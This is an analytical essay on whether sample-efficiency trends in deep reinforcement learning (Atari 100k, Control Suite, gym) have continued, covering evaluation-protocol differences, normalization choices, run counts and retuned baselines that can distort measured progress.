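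This happens to equal Dorner's figure for DQN's score, but it depends entirely on the straight-line assumption. If EfficientZero learned slowly at first and reached that score at 60,000 steps, the doubling time would be 20 months. Checking this requires the real curve, and Atari 100k curves are coarse. For example, *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests its agent only every 5,000 steps, and the agent acts at random for the first 2,000.

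Their figure has one panel per game. Each panel shows DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that practises in a learned model, only as a point at the end. A researcher can therefore record that DreamerV3's S is at most 100,000 steps for thresholds below the agent's final score, but can't tell how far below 100,000 S is.

### The Atari 100k sequence

The table lists the main results as human-normalized percentages. IQM is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Dates are from the first preprints, although some scores come from later revisions.

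| Agent | Date | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | March 2019 | 44 | 14 | – |
| CURL | April 2020 | 38 | 18 | – |
| DrQ | April 2020 | 36 | 27 | – |
| SPR | July 2020 | 70 | 42 | – |
| EfficientZero | October 2021 | 194 | 109 | – |
| DreamerV3 | January 2023 | 125 | 49 | 54 |
| BBF | May 2023 | 225 | 92 | 105 |
| EfficientZero V2 | March 2024 | 243 | 129 | – |
| MR.Q | January 2025 | 91 | 40 | 41 |
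| NASDAQ | June 2026 | 93 | 34 | 42 |
| OG-SPR | August 2026 | 81 | – | 42 |
| MeanQ-BBF | November 2026 | – | – | 96 |

The SPR paper collected the first four rows, and the rows for EfficientZero, BBF and EfficientZero V2 come from the papers that introduced them. The rows for DreamerV3, MR.Q and NASDAQ come from Liu and colleagues, who ran MR.Q themselves. MR.Q learns by predicting its own internal descriptions, as SPR does, while NASDAQ predicts the next screen. OG-SPR, which combines the two ideas, comes from *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, a second paper by largely the same team (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). MeanQ-BBF is Feigenbaum and colleagues' combination of five BBF networks.

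Progress at the frontier has slowed sharply since 2021. The best median rose from 14% to 109% in the 31 months between SimPLe and EfficientZero. It took another 29 months to reach 129%, and no later agent in the table came close to that. The best mean shows the same pattern.

A smaller rise in score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller saving in samples, because the last few points may be the hardest to gain. Under the straight-line assumption, a rough estimate is that EfficientZero V2 would pass its predecessor's final median after about 85,000 steps, a saving of 15% in 29 months. At that rate, sample efficiency doubles in about ten years, compared with 10.8 months for the step from SPR to EfficientZero. If the real curve flattens towards the end, EfficientZero V2 passed that median earlier and the slowdown is smaller than estimated here.

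Part of the explanation is probably that researchers turned to other goals. MR.Q's developers wanted one set of settings that works across very different benchmarks. NASDAQ has about five million parameters, a fortieth as many as DreamerV3, and its developers emphasize short training times. Neither result shows what a determined attempt to beat the Atari 100k record would achieve in 2026. MeanQ-BBF's result doesn't show this either, because it improved on BBF at a replay ratio of 2, while the original BBF paper reported an IQM of 105% at a higher ratio.

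Whether a new result counts as progress can also depend on the choice of average. When Liu and colleagues reran SPR, it had a mean of 65% and a median of 42%. NASDAQ's mean is 28 points higher, but its median is 8 points lower, and the two IQMs are nearly equal. Boxing, Krull and Crazy Climber together raise NASDAQ's mean by 30 points relative to SPR's, while the other 23 games combined lower it slightly. A best-so-far series would therefore count NASDAQ as an advance over SPR if it used the mean, but not if it used the median, as Dorner did.

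### Two headline savings

The best-known claim about sample efficiency in this period comes from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero and reports that it came close to DQN's performance at 200 million frames with 500 times less data. The two results are 80 months apart, and a 500-fold saving is 9.0 halvings of the data needed, so the doubling time for sample efficiency would be 8.9 months. By this measure, Dorner's trend appears to have continued and even sped up a little.

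However, the claim compares DQN's budget of 200 million frames with EfficientZero's 400,000. Nobody located the point where EfficientZero's curve crossed DQN's score, and it may not have reached that score, since the claim is only that it came close. The comparison also covers 26 games, whereas Dorner's threshold was a median over 57.

Even ignoring all this, the figure of 8.9 months is an average over a period in which progress slowed. The first 4.8 halvings, up to Rainbow, took 6.6 months each. The remaining 4.1 took 48 months, or 11.6 months each. If DQN, the starting point, could have managed with a tenth of the frames, as gwern suggested, the saving falls to 50-fold and the doubling time rises to 14.2 months.

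The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* beat the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, while Agent57 had needed 78 billion. This 200-fold reduction in frames over the 30 months from March 2020 to September 2022 gives a doubling time of 3.9 months.

Unlike DQN's median, this threshold requires an agent to beat the human score on every game, so S depends on whichever game takes longest. Agent57 needed only 5 billion frames for 51 of the games. If 51 games were enough, the new agent would need at most 390 million frames, at least a 13-fold saving, and the doubling time could be anything up to about 8 months. Dropping six games from the requirement could therefore double the estimated doubling time.

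This result doesn't belong in Dorner's series, which tracks the median. It could go in a separate series with "above human on all 57 games" as the threshold and Agent57 as the first entry. But two points are too few for a trend, and Agent57 is a weak baseline because its developers were trying to solve the last games with little regard for how many samples that took.

### The single-sample forecast

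Dorner found that the number of samples needed to score 400 on the Control Suite's Walker Walk task, learned from images, was halving every 4.5 months. Dorner pointed out that naively extrapolating this trend would bring the number down to a single sample in six and a half years, or February 2027 if counted from August 2020, when the data end. Dorner meant this as a warning against extrapolation and thought that learning consistent behaviour from one sample was most likely impossible.

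The forecast is specific enough to check. Six and a half years contain 17.3 halvings, so the trend line must have been at roughly 165,000 environment steps in August 2020. By August 2026, it would have fallen to two or three steps.

Liu and colleagues published OG-SPR that month. Their agent scored 968 on Walker Walk after 500,000 decisions, or 1 million environment steps, because the software applies each action twice. The agent acts at random and learns nothing for the first 10,000 decisions (20,000 steps), so S for a score of 400 must lie between 20,000 and 1 million steps.

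Even the lower limit is about 8,000 times what the trend predicts. The trend line passed 20,000 steps in autumn 2021, so OG-SPR is almost five years behind it at best. Going from 165,000 steps to 20,000 in six years would be three halvings, or one every two years.

This limit applies to one agent, and the true record could be lower. The random phase suits long runs, and NASDAQ has the same setting, but someone trying to reach 400 points as early as possible would shorten it. Even so, it is hard to see how any agent that learns from scratch could have kept up with the trend line. The line fell below 1,000 steps, the length of one Walker Walk episode, in the spring of 2023, so an agent on the trend since then would have had to learn to walk before its first episode ended.

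The final scores can't narrow the range because the task is now too easy to separate the newer agents after a million steps. DreamerV3, MR.Q and OG-SPR all score between 964 and 968 at that point, and even the older DrQ-v2 averages 766. The differences that matter for S come much earlier in the run. Liu and colleagues test their agents every 5,000 decisions, so their learning curves could locate a crossing to within 10,000 environment steps. That is still a wide margin for an agent that starts learning after 20,000 steps. Better estimates would require developers to test more often at the start of training.

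### Tasks that used to be out of reach

Harder tasks have the opposite problem. On Humanoid Walk, again from images, all six agents in the same study scored 15 or less after a million environment steps. The researchers therefore extended these runs and reported the scores at four points, which are enough to put limits on S without a plot.

| Agent | 1 million steps | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million |
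|---|---|---|---|---|
| OG-SPR | 15 | 86 | 226 | 316 |
| MR.Q | 3 | 3 | 5 | 48 |
| DrQ-v2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| DreamerV3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 200, OG-SPR's S is between 2 and 3 million steps, or about 2.8 million if the score rose linearly between those two points. The other agents did not reach 200 within 4 million steps, so their S is above 4 million. OG-SPR is therefore at least 1.3 times as sample-efficient as MR.Q at this score, but these results don't establish an upper limit on the ratio.

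At a score of 40 out of 1,000, which is hardly walking, MR.Q also has an S, because its score rose from 5 to 48 between 3 and 4 million steps. By interpolation, MR.Q reaches 40 at about 3.8 million steps and OG-SPR at about 1.35 million, a 2.8-fold difference. But MR.Q's 48 comes from five runs with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 93, so its crossing could easily move.

Dorner mentions the view that solving a previously unsolved task represents more progress than solving an old one with fewer samples. A best-so-far series doesn't measure this kind of progress, because it begins with the first result to reach the threshold, and that result adds nothing to the rate. OG-SPR's result on Humanoid Walk might well be the first entry in a series at 200 points, and we would need a second to calculate a doubling time.

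### Checking the gym trends

The same kind of test works for the simulated robots in gym, where agents receive the robot's state directly. An upper bound on the 2020 record is enough, and a million steps is a safe one because TD3 had already passed 6,000 points on HalfCheetah and 3,000 on Walker2d and Ant within that many steps in 2018. The table starts from a million steps and applies Dorner's doubling times over the 70 months from August 2020 to June 2026, when the NASDAQ paper appeared.

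| Task and threshold | Doubling time | Predicted S | NASDAQ's score after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 6,000 | 7.3 months | 1,300 | 16,742 |
| Walker2d, 3,000 | 10.9 months | 11,700 | 6,077 |
| Ant, 3,000 | 11.6 months | 15,300 | 7,871 |

On the gym tasks, NASDAQ takes 25,000 random steps before it starts learning, so it can't have met any of the three predictions. It comes closest on Ant, where the prediction is 15,300 steps, and is at least 19 times too slow on HalfCheetah. As on Walker Walk, a shorter random phase might help, and an algorithm designed for very short runs could do better. The final scores are still far above the thresholds. Progress on these tasks has been in how well agents run after a million steps, which S doesn't measure at thresholds of 6,000 or 3,000 points, so a series that started today would need higher ones.

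Changes to the tasks also make the record harder to extend. Dorner's series switched from version 1 of the gym tasks to version 2 or unspecified versions in 2019, and Liu and colleagues use version 5, which they describe as quite different from its predecessors. On their version of Hopper, none of the six agents they compare finishes above 3,000 points, although Dorner had enough results at that score on earlier versions to fit a trend. Combining the two sets of results would suggest that agents have become worse at Hopper. The safest way to connect them is to run one old algorithm, such as TD3, on both versions and measure how much its S changes.

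### What recent control papers report

Much recent work on continuous control aims to train larger networks without instability. BRO (2024) and SimbaV2 (2025) do this by regularizing the network, for example by keeping its internal signals within a stable range. *R2R2* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it safer to train many times on the same data by discouraging different parts of the agent's internal representation from carrying the same information. At 20 updates per step, this method raised the score of TD7, a descendant of TD3, by about 22% over 11 tasks. On the seven hardest tasks, all from the Control Suite, the normalized score rose from 1.02 to 1.32.

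These gains can't be converted into samples because Song and colleagues average each agent's score over the last fifth of training. If that average is above a threshold, the agent must have crossed it before the end of the run, but the average doesn't show when.

*FlashSAC* (Kim et al.) reports that, on representative tasks from a set of 40, its agent outperformed SimbaV2, MR.Q and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. It also plots training curves against environment steps, so S can be recovered. SimbaV2's final score would make a good threshold. SimbaV2's S is then roughly the length of its run, and FlashSAC's S is the number of steps its curve takes to reach that score. Because both curves come from one plot, they share the same task version and testing schedule, which makes the ratio of their S values more reliable than a comparison between papers. Placing this ratio in a longer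 series would require similar plots that compare each generation of algorithms with the next.

FlashSAC also shows how the field's aims have split between sample efficiency and training speed. With a single simulator, it makes one update per step. With 1,024 simulators running at once, it makes two updates per 1,024 steps, a replay ratio 512 times lower. Kim and colleagues train it for 50 million steps per task in this second mode, because fewer updates and larger batches save time. A humanoid robot could walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, compared with 3 hours for PPO. This is progress for anyone with a good simulator, but the 50-million-step runs would look very inefficient in a series that measures samples to threshold. The dataset should list the two modes in separate rows and record the aim of each.

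### Gains that don't transfer between gym and the Control Suite

An algorithm that is sample-efficient in Gym may not do well in the Control Suite, even though the two have similar robots and the same physics engine. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested Dyna-style algorithms, which, like MBPO, add simulated steps from a learned model to the training data. These algorithms performed well in Gym but often did worse in the Control Suite, sometimes sharply, even with the body's state as input. Adding simulated steps made results significantly worse in most of the Control Suite environments, and newer techniques meant to fix the underlying problems didn't help consistently.

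This extends the finding by Voelcker and colleagues that MBPO earned no reward on the Control Suite's Hopper. It also affects how to read the older gym record, because Dorner's gym data included MBPO. The gym doubling times are an unreliable guide to robot control in general, since gains in sample efficiency can disappear on a closely related set of tasks.

The scores collected by Liu and colleagues show that the problem also occurs with algorithms that aren't Dyna-style. All agents receive the body's state and train for a million environment steps. The gym scores are relative to an enlarged version of TD3, and the Control Suite scores are out of 1,000.

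| Agent | Gym, mean of 5 tasks | Control Suite, mean of 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 1.79 | 805 |
| MR.Q | 1.50 | 791 |
| OFENet with TD3 | 1.48 | 567 |
| TD7 | 1.16 | 660 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.66 | 530 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.36 | 783 |

OFENet, a 2020 method that learns to predict the next observation, is level with MR.Q in gym but 28% behind it in the Control Suite. TD-MPC2 has the opposite problem. It is by far the weakest agent in gym and nearly as good as MR.Q in the Control Suite. On gym's Hopper it scored 313, compared with 2,856 for NASDAQ, while on the Control Suite's Hopper Hop it had the best score of all six agents. (The gym results for TD-MPC2 are new runs, and the Control Suite ones come from the MR.Q paper, so differences in setup may account for some of this.)

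According to Liu and colleagues, OFENet is weak because some of the numbers that describe a robot's body vary over a much wider range than others, and errors in predicting those numbers dominate training. The prediction error was 139 on gym's Humanoid and 272 on the Control Suite's Dog Run, but at most 0.16 on the four other tasks they examined. When they rescaled the observations to similar ranges, OFENet's score on Humanoid rose from 6,063 to 8,470.

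In the Control Suite, however, the same change raised OFENet's mean only from 567 to 587, and its scores on all four dog tasks fell to almost zero, so unequal ranges can't fully explain the gap between the benchmarks. NASDAQ, which combines rescaling with a different way of training the network, did well on both. But its lead over MR.Q is much larger in gym (19%) than in the Control Suite (2%), so even an improvement that transfers can differ greatly in size between the two benchmarks.

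## Checking whether the evaluation protocol changed

A training curve can cross a threshold earlier because the agent learns faster or because its developers measured it under easier rules. Machado and colleagues reviewed how researchers used the Arcade Learning Environment and found that papers often compared scores obtained under different rules for starting, ending and scoring a game. Their review is the standard critique of Atari results, and the rules they recommend are a good checklist for combining old and new results in one series.

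### Rules that shift an Atari curve

The emulator is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same outcome. The no-op protocol discourages memorization by varying the start of the game with do-nothing actions. Machado and colleagues object that the game remains deterministic afterwards, and that these actions have no effect in Freeway. They recommend sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action at each frame with a probability of 0.25 instead of switching to the new one.

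In one test, sticky actions cut the average Space Invaders score of the Brute, a program that searches for the best sequence of actions and replays it, from 1,432 to 148. DQN's score hardly changed (673 and 687), probably in part because the delays are short. With a frame skip of 4, the old action lasts for a whole agent step only if the emulator repeats it four times in a row, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. Sticky actions therefore raise S a lot for an agent that exploits determinism and only a little for one that reacts to the screen, so no single conversion factor works for both.

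Many games give the player several lives. DQN's developers ended a training episode at the first lost life but let test episodes run until the game was over. Ending training episodes at a lost life can teach an agent to avoid dying, which would lower S, although Machado and colleagues mention evidence that it can also hurt performance. If a curve shows points per training episode and each episode covers only one life, the scores are lower than full-game scores and S is too high.

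Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) drew attention to the time limit on episodes in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* Most papers at the time stopped an episode after 30 minutes, but Machado and colleagues stopped it after 5 minutes. In games like Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so raising the limit from 5 to 30 minutes multiplies the score by about six and lowers S.

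The set of available actions also matters. The console has 18, but many papers let the agent choose only among those that do something in the game. With fewer useless actions to try, the agent should learn faster. For some games, this reduced set differs between releases of the software, which once made a Breakout result hard to reproduce.

The effect of exploration is harder to predict, because switching from exploratory to greedy evaluation could move S in either direction. In Q*bert, a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid, so a curve recorded while the agent is taking random actions may understate what it has learned. But Machado and colleagues note that agents with a little randomness tend to outscore fully greedy ones on Atari.

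DQN's developers tested the agent at intervals and reported the score of the best version instead of the last, which hides any later decline. When Machado and colleagues reran DQN on Asterix, its average score fell from 3,423 points after 100 million frames to 2,867 after 200 million. They recommend reporting the average of the last 100 training episodes at several points during the run. A plot of the best score so far can never fall, even if an early high score was luck.

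The averaging period can change which agent looks better. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), one version of the new agent beat PPO on 27 of 57 games and lost on 30 when scores were averaged over all of training. When they were averaged over the last 100 logged points, it won on 34 and lost on 22. In *ANO* (2026), by contrast, the agent led a rival called PAPO by 0.072 in human-normalized score over the whole run, but was practically level with it for every averaging period up to the last half of training. Learning early raises a whole-run average even if it doesn't change the final score.

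### The combined effect

Toromanoff and colleagues reran Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lost lives. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, a drop of 1.59 percentage points. The percentages are low because they use human world records as the reference. Rainbow's lead over DQN was about 1.8 points when both agents followed the same rules. A researcher who took DQN's score from a paper with strict rules and Rainbow's from one with loose rules could therefore measure a gain nearly twice as large as the real one.

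The rules may not account for the whole drop. Toromanoff and colleagues used their own implementation of Rainbow, trained it only once on most games, and changed all three rules together. The small effect of sticky actions on DQN suggests that something else contributed, but their experiment can't show what.

Papers from 2026 still don't share one protocol, so a paper's date is a poor guide to the protocol it used. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) follows the recommendations closely, with sticky actions, the full action set, no information about lives, and scores averaged over the last 10% of training. *ANO* ends training episodes when a life is lost and starts games with up to 30 no-ops, but it records a score only when the game is over. On Atari 100k, Liu and colleagues leave sticky actions off, while *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*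 (2026) uses them in only some runs.

In *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), the agent acts once every 16 frames instead of the usual 4, because its developers added a frame skip of 4 to software that already had one. The paper discloses this and uses the same setting in all its Atari runs, so comparisons within the paper remain fair. But dividing its frame count by 4 would give four times the actual number of agent steps.

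### Human reference scores

Human-normalized scores also depend on whose scores define 0% and 100%. In *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, Kielak (2020) tested OTRainbow, a retuned Rainbow that scored 2.5 on Boxing after 100,000 steps. Kielak used the human scores from the 2015 DQN paper, while Liu and colleagues used those from the Dueling DQN paper.

| Source of the reference scores | Random | Human | Normalized score for 2.5 points |
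|---|---|---|---|
| Kielak | 0.3 | 4.3 | 55% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.1 | 12.1 | 20% |
| Feigenbaum and colleagues | 0.3 | 12.0 | 19% |

On a single game, the choice of normalization reference doesn't matter as long as the threshold and the curve use the same one. Normalizing only relabels the vertical axis, so the curve still crosses another agent's score at the same point. It becomes a problem when someone takes a percentage from one paper and looks for it on a curve from another paper that uses a different reference.

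The choice of reference scores can affect a comparison of medians over many games even if everyone uses the same ones, because it affects which games end up in the middle. Kielak's table lists the raw scores of OTRainbow and SimPLe on all 26 games. If we normalize them with the reference scores that Liu and colleagues use, OTRainbow's median stays at 20.4%, but SimPLe's rises from 10.2% to 13.4%. This reduces OTRainbow's lead from 10.2 percentage points to 7.0.

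The mean is more sensitive to the choice of reference scores. The OG-SPR agent of Liu and colleagues scores 60 on Boxing, which is 499% of human level with their reference scores and 1,493% with Kielak's. Using Kielak's reference scores for this one game would raise the agent's mean over 26 games from 81% to about 119%.

The safest approach is therefore to collect raw scores and normalize them all with one set of reference scores. Even these tables need checking, because Kielak gives random scores of 248.8 for Assault and 233.7 for Asterix, while Feigenbaum and colleagues list the same two numbers the other way round. A normalized median can't be converted if the paper reports nothing else, because the conversion needs the score on every game.

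### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Suppose an agent plays eight games, once each, and its scores rise in a straight line from zero. After 100,000 steps they are 0%, 0%, 20%, 40%, 40%, 100%, 100% and 500%. The threshold is 40%.

| Average | Score after 100,000 steps | Steps to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 40,000 |
| Interquartile mean | 50% | 80,000 |
| Median | 40% | 100,000 |

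The choice of average changes S by a factor of 2.5. The mean crosses early because one game supplies most of the points, while the median depends only on the two middle scores. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, falls in between. With several runs per game, researchers usually calculate the median from each game's average score, but they calculate the interquartile mean from all the individual runs.

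Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* because a few exceptional games can't dominate it and it varies less between repetitions than the median. It would be a good choice for a new series, but a researcher extending Dorner's series still needs the median, because changing the average partway through would itself create a jump.

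### Scores from a handful of runs

Two runs of the same algorithm can differ because of random starting weights and random actions. To measure this effect on Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues trained several published agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then repeatedly drew a few of these runs per game, as if each draw were a separate paper, and calculated the median score each time.

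The medians varied enough to make some published rankings unreliable. For example, Kielak's OTRainbow had a higher published median than data-efficient Rainbow, but the larger experiment suggested that data-efficient Rainbow was probably the better agent. The expected median also depended on the number of runs. For SPR, it differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over DrQ. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that comparing medians reliably on this benchmark takes about 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than is feasible for most researchers.

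Some rankings were wrong because the methods had been scored by different rules. The CURL and SUNRISE papers reported the best scores reached during training and compared them with final scores from data-efficient Rainbow. When Agarwal and colleagues scored data-efficient Rainbow by CURL's rule, it scored far above CURL's published result. The difference in rules also explained much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement. Because DrQ's code had used unusual settings for random actions during evaluation, Agarwal and colleagues tested DrQ with the standard settings as a separate agent.

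Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems on other benchmarks. In runs of 200 million frames, the 95% intervals for C51 and a version of DQN with a newer optimizer overlapped substantially, although researchers generally consider C51 much better than DQN. On six image-based Control Suite tasks, most of the algorithms they examined didn't consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. These included SLAC, Dreamer, CURL, DrQ and SUNRISE, all of which appear in Dorner's data.

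This makes it unclear which of those algorithms deserves each record, but it doesn't cast much doubt on the overall trend. A doubling time of 4.5 months means that S falls about a hundredfold in two and a half years, far more than chance differences between similar agents could produce. The last few records are less certain because the gains are smaller and more groups were competing.

A stratified bootstrap gives an interval for an average score. It works like the resampling of papers for a doubling time, except that it resamples runs within each game so that every game keeps its weight. Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting intervals were reliable with as few as 10 runs per game. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 bootstrap repetitions but only three runs per game. The extra repetitions make the calculation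 more stable, but they don't compensate for having so few runs.

With released run logs, the same method works for S. The researcher repeatedly resamples whole training curves, averages them, and finds where the average crosses the threshold. Any averaged curve that never reaches the threshold should stay in the calculation as a lower bound.

### Training curves that end below the reported score

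Atari training curves rarely reach the papers' reported scores. Noise could explain this if the reported score comes from the best of many versions of the agent, because choosing the highest result biases the score upward. Among 200 equally good versions, each with one noisy test, the highest result would on average be about 2.7 standard deviations too high. Dorner argued that noise couldn't be the reason because it would put curves above the reported scores about as often as below, which is true if the reported score comes from the last version of the agent.

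Testing the best checkpoint a second time removes this selection bias, but the results table can still show higher scores than the training curve. The table can use the agent's best checkpoint for each game, whereas a median curve shows all the games at the same point in training. Random actions during training may lower the curve further.

The gap would do little harm if it were the same for every algorithm, but it was second largest for DQN, the earliest in the series, and this can make later progress look too fast. Suppose DQN scores 80% in the results table and its curve ends at 65%, while a later agent's curve is only 5% below its own final tests. The equivalent of DQN's 80% on the later agent's curve would be 76%, but a researcher who takes the threshold from DQN's curve would use 65%.

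If the later agent reaches 65% after 7 million frames and 76% after 9 million, using the lower score as the target makes the saving compared with DQN's 200 million frames appear to be 29-fold instead of 22-fold. With 32 months between the two papers, the doubling time is then 6.6 months instead of 7.2. The error would be larger if the later curve rose more slowly between the two scores. The best solution is to test saved versions of both agents in the same way throughout training.

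### New versions and different code

A change to the task can look like a change in learning speed. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, version 2 of the Gym robot tasks moved to a newer release of the software that connects them to the physics engine. Dorner's series stops using version 1 in 2019, and part of the increase in results that year comes from papers that don't state their version.

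Easier and harder versions distort a best-so-far series in different ways. Suppose algorithmic progress halves S four times in 48 months, so that sample efficiency has a doubling time of 12 months. If the new version also halves S for every algorithm, the record shows five halvings and a doubling time of 9.6 months. If the new version doubles S instead, the old record stands until someone improves on it by more than a factor of two, and the series falsely shows stagnation. A researcher can avoid both errors by building a separate series for each version and fitting both with the same slope but different starting levels. This requires several records on each side of the change.

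Differences in code can be just as misleading, because algorithms with the same name may have different parts. The Dopamine library's version of Rainbow has only three of the original's six extensions, leaving out double Q-learning, the dueling network and noisy networks. Hessel and colleagues also trained the original only once per game, without sticky actions. A difference between the two versions' curves is therefore weak evidence about the effect of either the missing parts or the evaluation rules alone.

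Faults in the emulator can also affect a curve and give a better agent a lower score. Toromanoff and colleagues found that on Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its recorded scores jumped between zero and a million.

### An audit table

These checks should come before the trend fit, starting with the results that set records.

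| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Correction or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported score is well above the end of the curve | Best version reported, or fewer random actions in testing | Compare the rules for the table and the plot | Take thresholds and S from curves with the same rules |
| Scores fall when a series moves to newer papers | Sticky actions, full action set or no life information | Find an agent with results under both sets of rules | Start a separate series, with no general conversion factor |
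| Scores on Atlantis or similar games differ about sixfold | Limits of 5 and 30 minutes | Compare the maximum episode lengths | Rerun with one limit, or leave the game out for all agents |
| A near-perfect agent's score suddenly collapses | Score counter overflow | Look for huge negative rewards in the log | Remove those rewards, or exclude the game |
| Equal raw scores give different percentages | Different human or random reference scores | Recalculate from the raw scores | Use one reference set, and exclude results without raw scores |
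| The mean sets a record but the median doesn't | Large gains on a few games | Look at the scores game by game | Use the same average throughout the series |
| A new record is only slightly better and rests on a few runs | Luck | Resample the training curves | Fit the trend with and without the record |
| Steps and frames don't differ by a factor of 4 | Unusual frame skip | Check the environment settings and any added skip | Convert with the actual number of frames per step |
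| S jumps when the task version changes | The task became easier or harder | Run one old algorithm on both versions | Fit separate starting levels, or split the series |
| One algorithm has two very different curves | Missing parts, another optimizer or other code differences | Compare the code and settings | Enter the implementations separately |

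## Checking whether retuning or compute produced the gain

SimPLe's lead over Rainbow in 2019 is the clearest case of a gain in sample efficiency that didn't come from the new idea. As published, Rainbow makes one network update for every four real steps. SimPLe trained its policy on at least 800,000 simulated steps after every 6,400 real ones, so it did far more learning per real step. Kielak calculated that if SimPLe had used DQN's updates, its replay ratio (updates per real step) would have been 31.5, or 126 times Rainbow's.

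Kielak then raised Rainbow's replay ratio from 1/4 to 8 and gave it the same 100,000 steps as SimPLe. Each agent scored higher on 13 of the 26 games. Rainbow finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks. On Freeway, where SimPLe had shown its largest advantage, the retuned Rainbow scored 25.0 and SimPLe scored 16.7.

Kielak also trained standard Rainbow for longer, which makes it possible to compare samples as well as scores. The table gives median human-normalized scores.

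| Agent | 100,000 steps | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Rainbow | 0.0% | 3.6% | 15.3% | 74.8% |
| Retuned Rainbow | 20.4% | 32.9% | – | – |
| SimPLe | 10.2% | – | – | – |

Standard Rainbow needed between 500,000 and 1 million steps to reach SimPLe's score, so SimPLe looks five to ten times as sample-efficient as standard Rainbow. But the retuned Rainbow passed the same score in under 100,000 steps, so none of that apparent gain can be credited to SimPLe's learned model.

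The benefit of retuning depends heavily on the threshold. If the retuned agent reached each of its two scores only at the point listed, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than standard Rainbow to reach 20.4%, but only two to four times fewer to reach 32.9%. Gwern's estimate of a tenfold gain from extra training therefore fits Rainbow at the lower score but is too high at the higher one. A single correction factor for "untuned" old results would be wrong at most thresholds.

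Kielak's experiment shows that an old algorithm with new settings and more computation could match SimPLe. Because Kielak changed the exploration phase and the target network updates as well as the replay ratio, shortening the first and making the second more frequent, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A second comparison in the same paper had a similar result. Episodic Backward Update, a 2019 method, replays whole episodes from end to beginning so that information about rewards spreads faster. It beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games after 2.5 million steps, but on only 14 when Kielak raised DQN's replay ratio to 1.

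### Replay as a form of planning

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides reached a similar result in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* and explained why to expect it. They define planning as using more computation, but no more data, to improve an agent's predictions or decisions. Training again on stored steps fits this definition, although researchers usually associate planning with learned models like SimPLe's.

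A replay buffer can serve as a limited model. Given a situation and an action that the agent has already tried there, the buffer returns the reward and the next situation that followed. A perfect learned model would return the same answer in a game without randomness, and an imperfect one would return a worse answer. So we shouldn't expect an algorithm to beat replay if it only uses its model to simulate steps from situations it has already seen, and then trains on those steps in the usual way.

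Using a model in this way can also make training unstable. For simple linear value estimates of a fixed policy, the three researchers prove that replaying whole stored episodes uniformly is stable, whereas starting from stored situations and letting a model predict the next one can make the estimates grow without limit. The model may lead to situations that are rare or absent in the buffer. Training never corrects their values directly, but still changes them as a side effect of other updates. (This can happen but doesn't have to, and SimPLe trained well enough.)

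To test the argument on Atari, they gave Rainbow one update per step (a replay ratio of 1), included 20 real rewards in its targets instead of 3, and started training after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. Their settings table also lists a smaller network and a higher learning rate. Later papers used this version, data-efficient Rainbow, as a baseline. It matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps, finished about 25% higher, and scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. It trained on 3.2 million replayed steps, about a fifth as many as SimPLe simulated.

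Unlike Kielak, van Hasselt and colleagues varied some of the changes separately. Updating at every step instead of every fourth step made more difference than any change they tried to the number of rewards per target. They also tried updating every fourth step with batches four times as large. The agent then replayed the same amount of data as when it updated at every step, but did significantly worse. The amount of replayed data is therefore not enough to judge how intensively an agent trains, because the number of updates also matters.

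Learned models can still be useful because they can predict what would happen if the agent tried something new in its current situation, which a replay buffer can't do. The researchers suggested that models would help more with choosing actions than with producing training data. EfficientZero later used its model to search ahead before each move, and its median score on Atari 100k was several times that of data-efficient Rainbow.

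### An old network with new settings

Researchers can also choose the wrong older algorithm as the baseline. DrQ's developers reported a median score 82% above that of data-efficient Rainbow. Korkmaz retrained plain Dueling DQN with DrQ's settings and got a median of 0.23. Against that baseline, the gain from adding image augmentation is only 11%, or about 17% using the median of 0.27 that the SPR paper lists for DrQ. Dueling DQN scored 15% higher than DrQ did in a later rerun by Agarwal and colleagues, which would mean that the augmentation did harm.

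That last conclusion is doubtful, because the rerun kept DrQ's unusual settings for random actions. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues), which introduced BBF, reports a median of 0.31 for DrQ with the standard settings, 36% above Korkmaz's result for Dueling DQN. But Dueling DQN might also improve with the standard settings, so the only way to find out what augmentation adds is to run both agents with each set of settings. The choice of average also matters, because Double DQN (0.32) and C51 (0.31) have slightly higher mean scores than Dueling DQN (0.29).

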